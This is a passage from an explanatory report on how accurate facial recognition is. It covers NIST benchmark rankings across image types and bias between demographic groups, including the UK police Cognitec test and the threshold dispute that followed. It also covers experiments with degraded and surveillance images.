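Miss rates are between 2.4 and 4 times as high on webcam images as on mugshots, but the ranking of the eight algorithms barely changes. The rank correlation between mugshots and webcam images is 0.97, compared with −0.27 between mugshots and press photographs. NEC's algorithm is the best on mugshots but second worst on press photographs, while Cognitec's moves from joint last to second best.

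Chance is an unlikely explanation, since NIST searched for more than 300,000 people in the press photographs. But eight algorithms are too few to establish that the order generally reverses, and their miss rates on press photographs are fairly close. The safer conclusion is that a sevenfold advantage on mugshots can disappear on uncontrolled pictures. A buyer with uncontrolled pictures would have learned little from either the mugshot ranking or the webcam ranking.

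More recent rankings also depend on the images, though less so. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, NEC led half of the identification categories in early 2024, including kiosk pictures, while two Chinese companies led in others, Cloudwalk on profile views and SenseTime on webcam images.

Rankings in the one-to-one track also varied with the type of image in 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm from the American developer ROC came fourth on mugshots but 14th when the border photograph showed a head turned by at least 45 degrees. An Onfido algorithm ranked 131st on border-kiosk comparisons and 181st on turned heads, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026).

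Algorithms also miss more matches when the stored photograph is older. For the 2019 report, NIST enrolled the earliest picture of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with pictures taken up to 18 years later. At an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, a Microsoft algorithm missed 2.7% of searches when the two pictures were at most two years apart and 25.9% when the gap was 14 to 18 years. An NEC algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. A police force with old custody photographs on its watchlist could lose a quarter of its matches with one product and very few with another, and searching with street camera images could add to those losses.

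### A minimum standard for entry

In October 2026, NIST set a new accuracy threshold for the identification track. Newcomers must now meet a minimum standard in one-to-one verification (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Under the 2019 report, developers already had to demonstrate high accuracy in verification before entering.

The rule should keep weak algorithms out of the identification tables, but a listing there is still poor evidence that a product will work on a street. ROC argues in its slides that one-to-one performance carries over to nearly every use, but also notes that error rates among the ten best mugshot algorithms vary much more in one-to-many searches than in one-to-one comparisons. Algorithms that look almost equal at the entry stage can therefore perform quite differently in a search.

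### Video and masks

NIST has also tested algorithms in conditions much closer to surveillance. For its 2017 report, *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, 16 commercial suppliers submitted 36 prototype algorithms. NIST ran them on 109 hours of video, with galleries of up to 48,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images*. The footage included crowded public spaces, business meetings and television.

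At an airport boarding gate, the best algorithm identified about 94% of passengers walking past a camera. In a sports arena, the leading algorithms identified between 36% and 87% of people, depending on the camera's position. The developers submitted these algorithms in December 2015, so the absolute figures are long out of date, but camera position still matters because it affects the angle, size and lighting of every face. NIST's recommendations included small galleries, a dedicated design effort and field tests to calibrate the system, which a ranking of algorithms does not provide.

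NIST repeated the exercise with harder footage in 2024. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes video from more than 300 metres away, where turbulent air can distort the image, and from cameras mounted high above the crowd. NIST's slides on the test also list people who never face the camera directly. They mention that video has an advantage over still images because the software gets several frames of the same person and may need only one good one. NIST scheduled the public report for late 2024 or early 2025.

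The pandemic let NIST test algorithms on a sudden change in the images. Its first mask study, in July 2020, used 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The researchers digitally drew masks on border photographs and compared them one-to-one with unmasked portraits. The best algorithms failed on about 0.3% of same-person pairs without masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of the masked pairs. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more failures.

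Later in 2020, a second study added 65 newer algorithms, some of which handled masks much better. But when both photographs showed masked faces, false match rates for most algorithms rose tenfold to a hundredfold. This fits the suggestion by Kim and colleagues that models rely on features many people share when details are missing. If staff had enrolled in masks, an access gate that kept its old threshold could have admitted many more masked strangers.

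NIST kept updating its mask results until 2022. It added masks to photos digitally, which kept everything else in the picture constant and made it easier to measure the effect of a mask. But digital masks look more uniform than the crumpled, shadowed and slipping masks people wore, so the results predict accuracy on real masks less well.

### Is the benchmark too easy?

Canmetin and colleagues argue that vendors' accuracy figures, now as high as 99.95%, do not reflect real use because the test images are too clean, the galleries too small and the people pictured unrepresentative.

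Canmetin and colleagues are mostly right about the images, and NIST agrees with them. In its 2021 report, NIST attributes the low error rates to "mostly excellent cooperative live-capture mugshot images" and warns that accuracy will fall elsewhere. Canmetin and colleagues describe the webcam pictures as coming from service desks, but NIST says they come from detention operations. NIST reports webcam and mugshot results separately, so the 14% share of webcam images does not affect the headline figure. Canmetin and colleagues do not discuss the kiosk or border tests, which are harder. Still, none of these sets includes images taken on a rainy street, and a vendor who quotes only the mugshot result is ignoring NIST's warning.

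Some developers would prefer a test with fewer poor images. In its slides, ROC asks whether NIST should remove images so poor that every leading algorithm fails on them, or give vendors credit for flagging them. Giving credit makes sense where staff can take another picture. But removing such images would hide misses that police will have with street cameras.

The objection about gallery size is weaker for a street watchlist, because NIST's gallery of 12 million is more than 6,000 times the size of the watchlist of 1,800 in the Corsight estimate. The objection is reasonable for the services Canmetin and colleagues have in mind, which search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, but accuracy on clean images seems to fall only slightly as the gallery grows. One NEC algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches among 640,000 people and 0.31% among 12 million.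 Grother and colleagues describe the growth in this error rate as roughly a power law with an exponent of about 0.06. Extrapolating to 1.2 billion people gives about 0.4%, although that is a hundred times more people than the data cover.

Accuracy probably falls much faster with gallery size when the images are poor. On the surveillance benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, each tenfold increase in gallery size lowered first-place accuracy by about eight percentage points. NIST's 2021 searches with webcam, border, kiosk and profile pictures used galleries of 1.6 million, so they offer little guidance for someone who wants to search a blurred shop-camera picture against hundreds of millions of faces.

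Canmetin and colleagues illustrate the problem of representativeness with the National Physical Laboratory's street test, which had too few people aged 12 to 18 and none under 12. NIST's image sets contain a different mix of people from a British town centre. The mugshots show people arrested in the United States, in whatever proportions the police photographed them, and the visa portraits show applicants for immigration benefits. NIST publishes separate reports on demographic groups, but its overall miss rate is an average over the people in these sets. A test on adult custody photographs also can't support conclusions about children.

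### What the test leaves out

NIST tests only the recognition engine, from finding the face in a supplied picture to returning a list of candidates, and not the buyer's camera. In its 2021 study of flight boarding, NIST cautioned that results in operation may differ because of cameras and settings it could not control.

NIST's tests also mostly leave out the task of finding faces in a crowd. Border and kiosk pictures sometimes include a bystander, and the software should choose the largest and most central face. A street system has to find every face in every frame, and a face it misses cannot trigger an alert. Detection was easier still with the 2019 press photographs, because people had marked each face by hand and NIST cropped the picture before giving it to the software. The miss rates of 31% to 38% on those photographs therefore exclude much of the difficulty of finding the face.

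NIST's tests also omit the user's own gallery. In the visa tests, every enrolled portrait comes from an attended interview, so only the probe image is of poor quality. A watchlist may contain old custody pictures, cropped social media photographs and duplicates under different names. Running the vendor's software on the actual watchlist, with known people as probes, would reveal problems that NIST's rankings cannot show.

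The test also ends before anyone looks at the candidates. In its investigation results, NIST assumes that a reviewer will recognise the right face if it is on the list, and it states in its reports that reviewers' errors are out of scope. If the right person is among the 50 candidates in 99% of searches but the reviewer picks that person only 80% of the time, the combined success rate is about 79%. The reviewer may also pick a stranger when the right person is not on the list.

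## Differences in error rates between demographic groups

NIST's headline error rates are averages over everyone in its image sets. The same software can make far more errors with some groups of people than with others, so using it on a different mix of people can change the error rates even if the cameras stay the same. Researchers use the term "demographic differential" for a difference in error rates between groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity or origin.

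### NIST's 2019 study

Much of the early debate about bias relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from recognising someone. To measure bias in recognition itself, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people for *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, usually known as NISTIR 8280.

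The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa portraits, and pictures of travellers at the border. Only the border pictures were generally poor in quality. The mugshot records listed each person's race, but the other collections listed only country of birth. The researchers used country as a stand-in for ethnicity and included only 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration.

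| | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference between groups | 10 to more than 100 times | usually less than 3 times |
| Origin | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, lowest for East Europeans | Varies with the type of image |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

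These patterns do not hold for every algorithm. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Some one-to-many algorithms, including Idemia's, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues did not average across algorithms because the results varied and a buyer normally uses only one.

Which groups had the highest miss rates depended on the type of image. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates, and Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest miss rates, especially older people. The researchers attributed the difference to image quality, because police take mugshots with a standard setup designed to work for all skin tones. They also warned that the mugshot result might reflect the number of years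 between the two photographs. In either case, a buyer who compared groups only on mugshots could have misjudged which group a border camera would miss most often.

The study used no internet photographs and no surveillance video, so it did not measure how large the differences are on a street.

### Why misses and false positives have different causes

A miss happens when two pictures of one person look too different, often because of the photography. NIST's page of current results, *FRTE Demographics*, gives two examples: lighting that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or very short person, who then appears at an angle.

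False positive rates differ between groups even in excellent portraits. The differences arise because an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than to pairs from others. A likely reason is that developers trained it on too few faces from those groups, which would explain why some Chinese algorithms do well on East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues did not test this explanation or try to find the technical causes of their results.

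False positive rates differ between groups much more than false negative rates do, partly because the match threshold sits far out in the tail of the scores for pairs of different people. If those scores follow a normal curve and one group has a false positive rate of one in a million, a group whose scores are just over one standard deviation higher has a rate a hundred times as high. If the system misses 1% of same-person pairs, lowering their scores by one standard deviation raises the miss rate only about ninefold, to 9%.

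Almost all systems use one threshold for everyone, since they usually can't adjust it to the person in front of the camera. Many academic studies instead set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false positive rate, and then compare miss rates. This hides the differences in false positive rates, which are larger than the differences in miss rates.

Canmetin and colleagues criticised NIST for testing on images that are too clean. NIST replies in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, that high false positive rates for some groups do not require poor images. This is a fair but partial answer, because NIST also acknowledges in the slides that poor images may widen or narrow the differences between groups, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully characterised the effect.

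### Comparing people who resemble each other

If a tester pairs strangers at random, many pairs will be as different as a young man and an elderly woman. Almost any algorithm can tell them apart, so the false match rate looks very low. Real impostors are harder to detect, because someone who borrows a passport will pick one that belongs to a person of the same sex and a similar age. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing strangers by age, sex and race gave a false match rate about a hundred times higher than pairing them at random.

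NIST now measures false matches only between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. According to its slides, one algorithm from the company Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

In a search, false positives also depend on who is in the gallery. NIST (2022) extends the usual formula for converting false match rates into FPIR to cover several groups. For a person from group i, it is

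FPIR_i = 1 − Π_j (1 − FMR_ij)^n_j ≈ Σ_j FMR_ij × n_j,

where n_j is the number of gallery images from group j, and FMR_ij is the rate at which the software falsely matches people from groups i and j. The approximation holds when the rates are low, and the comparisons must be independent, as in the simpler formula.

NIST gives a hypothetical example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between women and men. About 18% of searches for women who are not in the gallery would return a false match, compared with 0.8% of such searches for men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery. Adding more women would increase the difference.

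### The test of the UK police software

The National Physical Laboratory also compared demographic groups in its test of the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database. It ran the test for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and dated its report October 2025. The 401 volunteers came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. They were 12 to 76 years old and included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people.

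The testers collected four kinds of still image:

- custody-style photographs, taken indoors with even lighting and a plain background
- smartphone photographs like those an officer might take on patrol
- ordinary camera photographs, taken indoors and outdoors without flash
- selfies, in whatever pose the volunteer chose

The gallery held about 180,000 real custody images of about 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 images for each sex within each of the three ethnic groups. This balance makes it easier to compare the software's performance across groups, because no group has more chances to produce a false match.

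Without a threshold, the right person came first in 99.91% of mated searches, and there was almost no difference between groups. The differences appeared once the testers applied a threshold. The table gives the share of non-mated searches that returned somebody:

| Group | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
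| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, which separate results for Black people and for women would not have shown.

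Misses followed a different pattern from false positives. At the strictest threshold, 0.90, there were no false positives, but the software found only 83.0% of Black men, compared with 90.1% of Black women, 91.3% of white people and 97.9% of Asian people. No single ranking of the groups would be right for both kinds of error.

The white rate of 0.04% is very uncertain. Its standard error is also 0.04%, which is what a single false positive from one volunteer would produce. The widely repeated claim that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women is therefore based on about one false positive among white women. The true ratio could easily be 20 or several hundred. The evidence that a large difference exists is much stronger. The laboratory put the probability of seeing such a gap between white people and the others by chance at less than 0.1%.

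The ratio could also be quite different in the real database, which holds about 19 million custody images, over 100 times as many as the test gallery, and is not demographically balanced. If its mix resembled that of the arrests the laboratory lists for 2020 to 2022, about 1% of the images would show Black women and 13% white women. That is about six times as many Black women as in the test and more than 80 times as many white women. By NIST's formula, false positives would rise for both groups. The hundredfold difference in FPIR would shrink to less than tenfold, even though the software would be just as likely as before to confuse any two Black women.

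In this kind of search, a false positive harms somebody in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated the demographics of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. If the police searched for people in proportion to arrests, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates despite being about 1% of those arrested, while White men would make up 29% despite being 69% of those arrested. If the police ran equal numbers of searches for each group, the share of Black women would be 37%, so the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the bias in the software.

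All of these figures come from sharp photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes. If a smartphone picture was blurred or the person had blinked, the photographer took another. For 28 pictures with odd results, the testers used a feature that lets the operator mark the eyes by hand. They allowed sunglasses and sunhats in most of the photographs, but included nothing closer to the dark, compressed stills that police get from a shop's CCTV. The test therefore cannot show whether the differences between groups would be larger or smaller on such images.

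### Reducing the differences to one number

A table of error rates for 50 groups and several hundred algorithms is hard to use. In 2022, NIST published a draft report, NISTIR 8429, on ways to summarise the differences between groups. The simplest measure divides the worst group's error rate by the best group's. Another divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. A third, the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, measures how unevenly errors are spread across groups. International standards now require the last two.

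The Cognitec results at a threshold of 0.75 can serve as an example. The geometric mean of the six rates is the sixth root of their product:

(38.5 × 6.2 × 20.9 × 15.8 × 3.2 × 1.6)^(1/6) = 8.6%.

The worst rate, 38.5% for Black women, is 4.5 times the geometric mean and 24 times the best rate, 1.6% for white men. In its leaderboard for searches, NIST prefers the geometric mean to comparisons with a single best group. The mean has the advantage that one unusually low rate affects it less.

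The measure has two serious weaknesses, though. First, it can appear to improve when every group is worse off. At a threshold of 0.70, it falls from 4.5 to 2.6, even though error rates rise for every group and the false positive rate for Black women goes from 38.5% to 71.6% of searches. Second, it can be undefined. At 0.80, the rate for white men is zero, so the geometric mean is zero and the ratio can't be calculated. A buyer therefore needs to see the error rates as well as the summary ratio.

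Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that bias had decreased by the time of NIST's draft, but that the size of the decrease was difficult to measure. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the company Fime and academic partners shows that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

### Results up to 2026

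In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the ranking of the leading verification algorithms had changed, but differences between demographic groups persisted.

The size of the differences depends heavily on the algorithm. For its identification leaderboard, NIST searches good portraits against 727,975 border photographs of people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. With one algorithm NIST uses as an example, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. The gallery includes more than three times as many East Asian women, but this explains only a small part of the difference. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times the rate for East European women. NIST advises system owners to set the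 threshold for the group with the highest FPIR. This reduces false alerts for that group, but the system will then miss more people in every group.

Cognitec's algorithms have also improved. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares those the company sent to NIST in 2018 and 2024. The worst-affected group in both was West African women aged 65 and over, whose false match rate fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. The lower rate is still more than 150 times the 0.003% overall rate that NIST uses to set each algorithm's threshold.

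The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020, because the police were still using it for the Police National Database. The current version was 5.9, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that the upgrades, which the database had not received, had greatly reduced bias.

### The dispute over the police threshold

UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition software was biased, more than a year before the public did. According to National Police Chiefs' Council documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the council then ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

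The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop in searches with a result from 14,000 to 3,500. According to the documents, the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

Neither percentage measures how many of the potential matches were correct, so they are weak evidence of how much useful information the police lost. On the laboratory's sharp photographs, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 loses only about 8% of correct matches. If police pictures were that good, most of the lost leads must have been wrong. But the police often search with poor pictures, which lower the scores of correct matches, so the higher threshold may have removed many of those too. To find out, the police would need to repeat searches from cases where other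 evidence had established the person's identity.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the police's operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of mated searches in the test. The laboratory measured 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the setting is probably 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the test's FPIR for Black women was already 9.9%.

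The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups, but only "in a limited set of circumstances". It pointed out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every potential match, and that the police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. It also said that it had bought a new algorithm, due for operational testing in early 2026, and had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

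In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian. The inspectors also found that officers had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence. The human checks that the Home Office relied on were therefore less dependable than it had suggested in its reply.

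It is unclear whether the new algorithm is in use. The Home Office expected it to become operational during 2026, but the inspectors' findings suggest the police were still using the old one for at least part of the inspection. Earlier in November, the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026).

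### Is "not statistically significant" a good standard of fairness?

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". This matches the second of three definitions in the National Physical Laboratory's report, which calls a system equitable if the groups' results do not differ at all, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people affected.

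By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the groups' true error rates are equal. There is good reason to apply some test of this kind, because two groups of volunteers will almost never have exactly the same error rate, even if the software treats them identically. And a tester who makes a dozen independent comparisons has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference in a system that has the same true error rate for every group. Without such a test, a vendor could lose a contract because one volunteer had a lookalike in the gallery.

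However, a result that is not significant may only mean that the test was too small. At a threshold of 0.90, for example, the Cognitec software found 83.0% of Black men and 90.1% of Black women. A gap that large, 7.1 percentage points, had a 5.1% probability of arising by chance, so it was not significant. The gap between white and Black people was only 4.4 points, but it was significant because those groups had more volunteers. With twice as many Black volunteers and the same rates, the probability for the larger gap would have been about 0.5%. Statistical significance therefore does not measure fairness, since a standard based on it would pass the larger gap and fail the smaller one.

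False positives are even harder to judge because so few occur at strict thresholds. The laboratory considered the differences at 0.85 too small to assess as significant. Its percentages imply roughly nine false positives in 3,914 searches, of which about seven came from Black women, two from Asian men and none from white people. That may still be chance. If only two women accounted for all seven, and they were equally likely to be any of the 142 Black or white women in the test, both would be Black about 18% of the time. But this does not seem to be good evidence that the software treats everyone alike, especially when the same pattern is so strong at 0.80.

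At a threshold of 0.90, none of the 60 Black women produced a false positive, but with so small a sample, the true share of Black women who would produce one in a gallery of that size could still be as high as about 5%. The police gallery is over 100 times larger, so the share there could be higher.

Very large tests have the opposite problem. With 300,000 searches in each group, the difference between miss rates of 0.10% and 0.12% would be statistically significant, although few people would consider it unfair. A vendor is therefore more likely to meet the standard with a small test than with a thorough one.

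Testers would do better to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and then require the test to rule out anything larger. A test with too few volunteers would then fail to show that the system is fair, instead of passing it by default. Choosing this limit is a political decision as much as a technical one. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any biometric application.

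In its written summary, the Home Office claims only that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", which is weaker than what its spokesperson said. The old software also had no significant demographic variation in false positives at a threshold of 0.85. The police had tried a stricter setting and abandoned it within about a month because it produced too few leads. Whether the new algorithm is fairer in practice will depend on the threshold the police choose and on how well it recognises people in the poor images they have.

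## Experiments with degraded and surveillance images

Researchers can measure the effect of poor images by damaging good photographs by known amounts or by collecting poor ones from real cameras. Deliberate damage isolates the effect of a single fault, such as blur. Real footage usually combines several faults, but most collections of it cover only a few hundred people.

### Damaging good images in steps

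Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated 50,000 synthetic faces, which let them vary head pose by measured amounts across thousands of faces. They changed contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution, one at a time. In each of 256 rounds, they compared 167 altered faces against a gallery of 167 originals. About half of the altered faces had their original in the gallery. They used ArcFace, an open-source face recognition model, with the threshold its developers recommend.

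Misses increased as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives were generally most common near the original quality and became rarer with more damage, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Cuellar and colleagues write in their discussion that both kinds of error increase with damage, but their results for false positives contradict this.

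They also conclude that even on the worst images, face recognition is far more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. The evidence for this is thin. The false positive rate they compare with those of fingerprint and firearms analysis comes from NIST's one-to-one tests on good images. Their own gallery also held only 167 people. If only 1 in 10,000 non-mated searches of that gallery returned somebody, the usual formula would give a false positive rate of about 45% for a gallery of a million.

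The experiment probably understates misses too, because each mated probe was an altered copy of its gallery picture. Two separate photographs of one person also differ in age, expression, lighting and camera.

### Why studies disagree about false positives

Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame studies searches with photographs of real people. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) cites the group's earlier findings of false positive rates above 20% on poor images. Those findings seem to contradict the experiment with synthetic faces, but the paper's new results suggest that both can be right, depending on the threshold.

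Pangelinan and colleagues used mugshots of 12,926 Black men. They searched with recent pictures of 2,123 of them, both with and without the same man's older pictures in the gallery. Some probes were intact, and others had been shrunk until there were only about six or five pixels between the eyes. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether the man was in the gallery:

- a fixed threshold, set on the intact mugshots
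- a retuned threshold, set separately for each level of damage so that the two kinds of error were about equally common
- agreement, which accepts a result only if ten recognisers all rank the same person first

With two pictures of each man in the gallery, the results were:

| | Intact | About 6 pixels | About 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: enrolled men accepted | 99.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
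| Fixed threshold: strangers accepted | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retuned threshold: enrolled men accepted | 99.8% | 89.5% | 64.4% |
| Retuned threshold: strangers accepted | 0.2% | 10.8% | 34.9% |
| Agreement: enrolled men accepted | 100% | 84.2% | 33.0% |
| Agreement: strangers accepted | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

With the fixed threshold, false positives disappear, but so do almost all the correct matches, as happened with synthetic faces. Retuning the threshold recovers many of those matches, but at five pixels the system then accepts a third of strangers. A police force that lowers its threshold because poor pictures produce too few leads is making the same trade-off, probably without knowing either error rate.

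The retuned threshold is also better than anything a real operator could achieve, because the researchers set it using the correct answers for each gallery and level of damage. An operator does not have these answers and may receive a sharp image and a badly degraded one on the same day.

### Judging whether the person is in the gallery

The agreement method checks whether different recognisers rank the same person first, without using similarity scores. If the right person is in the gallery, the recognisers should tend to put that person first; otherwise, each is likely to pick a different lookalike. An earlier method from the group, described by Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, needs only one recogniser but several photographs of each enrolled person. It looks at where the top-ranked person's other photographs appear in the results. These should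 also be near the top for a correct match, but may be far down the list for a stranger who has a similar beard or expression in just one picture.

Bhatta and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge whether the person being searched for was in the gallery, using the ranks of three other photographs. In one of their datasets, half of the searches were for people in the gallery, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the search photographs were shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, the method was right 50% of the time with FaceNet, an older recogniser, and 90% to 94% of the time with AdaFace, a newer one designed for poor images. With real photographs of people in sunglasses, it was right about 95% of the time with AdaFace. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers trained a separate network for each kind of damage and each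 demographic group, and a user would have to know which one to apply.

The agreement method needs no such training. At five pixels it finds only a third of enrolled men, but when it accepts somebody, the name is right 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the retuned threshold. Both ranges cover only searches for men who are in the gallery. The agreement method also accepts 1.6% of strangers, so if one search in ten is for an enrolled person, only about two in three of all its accepted results would be right.

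Adding recognisers makes the method stricter. With one photograph per man in the gallery and five pixels between the eyes, two recognisers accept 52% of enrolled men and 25% of strangers, while ten accept 28% of enrolled men and 2% of strangers. All ten were versions of AdaFace trained on the same images from different starting points, so they may make some of the same mistakes. A larger gallery would also contain more lookalikes on whom all ten could agree, and NIST's largest gallery has about a thousand times as many people as this one.

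### Differences between groups on poor images

Cuellar and colleagues found that false positives were more common for Black people, especially Black women, but that the differences between groups narrowed as the images became more degraded. Differences in miss rates widened, with Asian and Black women often having the highest rates. The faces were synthetic, so the race labels came from software.

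A larger study, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026), reached a different conclusion about false positives. Geradts generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups, placed them in everyday scenes and turned the results into simulated CCTV stills and video. Eight recognisers, including a commercial one used in forensic work, compared these images with passport photographs. The groups hardly differed on pairs of passport photographs. On stills and video, people of Afro-Caribbean, South Asian or Southeast Asian ancestry had false match rates double or triple the average, and Europeans had a rate of almost zero.

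Cuellar and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so false positives fell towards zero for everyone, leaving little room for differences. Geradts instead reset it for each type of image to give an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Differences that disappear at a strict threshold can therefore return when an operator lowers the threshold to cope with CCTV images.

Even on excellent portraits, NIST has found large differences in false matches between demographic groups. Geradts may have found such similar results across groups because the study had removed synthetic people whose passport photographs looked too much like someone else's. These people were the most likely to cause false matches between passport photographs. With one image generator, this step removed 70% of West African candidates and 26% of Northern European ones.

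Geradts also tested two collections of real faces and found that most of the difference between groups was already present in the original images, where white people had only 0.13 to 0.17 times the average false match rate. Reducing the images to CCTV quality changed little in one collection. In the other, the ratio between the worst and best groups went from 6–19 to 9–20, depending on the recogniser.

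In court, an expert may report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a similarity score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts found that using a single conversion from scores to ratios overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others. For example, if an Indonesian suspect and a Northern European suspect both received a ratio of 1,000, calibrating separately for each group would give about 470 for the Indonesian and 2,600 for the Northern European, relative to the average group. The bias had the same direction on real faces but was half as large with a different image generator, so these numbers are only illustrative.

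### Collections from real cameras

Real surveillance images are harder to collect because somebody has to know who is in them. The IJB-S surveillance benchmark covers only 202 people. The US government's BRIAR programme funds research on recognising people from long distances and high cameras. One of its test protocols covers 615 people, according to *TransFIRA* (2025), a study of image quality. By comparison, IJB-C, a benchmark of varied web images, covers 3,531.

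Collections this small can reveal a high miss rate, but they can't establish that the false positive rate is low. If 130 people who are not on a watchlist walk past a camera without causing an alert, the true false positive rate could still be over 2%, which would mean more than 600 false alerts in a crowd of 30,000.

Some collections also leave out the worst images. For *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) captured 11,164 faces with cameras in offices, on a campus and on roads. They kept 5,004 after removing near-duplicates, badly hidden faces, heads turned more than 60 degrees and faces smaller than 96 by 96 pixels. CCTV designers accept 80 pixels across a face for the "validate" grade, so this collection excludes many faces that a camera installed to that standard would capture.

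Software settings can also exclude difficult images from a test without anyone intending it. The commercial system in the Geradts study found no face in 22% of images at its default setting for minimum eye distance. Lowering the setting reduced this to 3.3%. Most of the recovered images were CCTV stills and video with small faces, which such a test is meant to include. A tester who kept the default and reported errors only on images where the system found a face would have published a much better result.

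### Enhancing faces

Police and camera makers can try to repair a poor image before searching with it. Enhancement software sharpens a face by filling in details that are plausible for faces in general, so the result may look better but resemble the wrong person. Jiang and colleagues found that the cameras they used switch on enhancement automatically in poor conditions, so an investigator may receive an altered image without asking for one.

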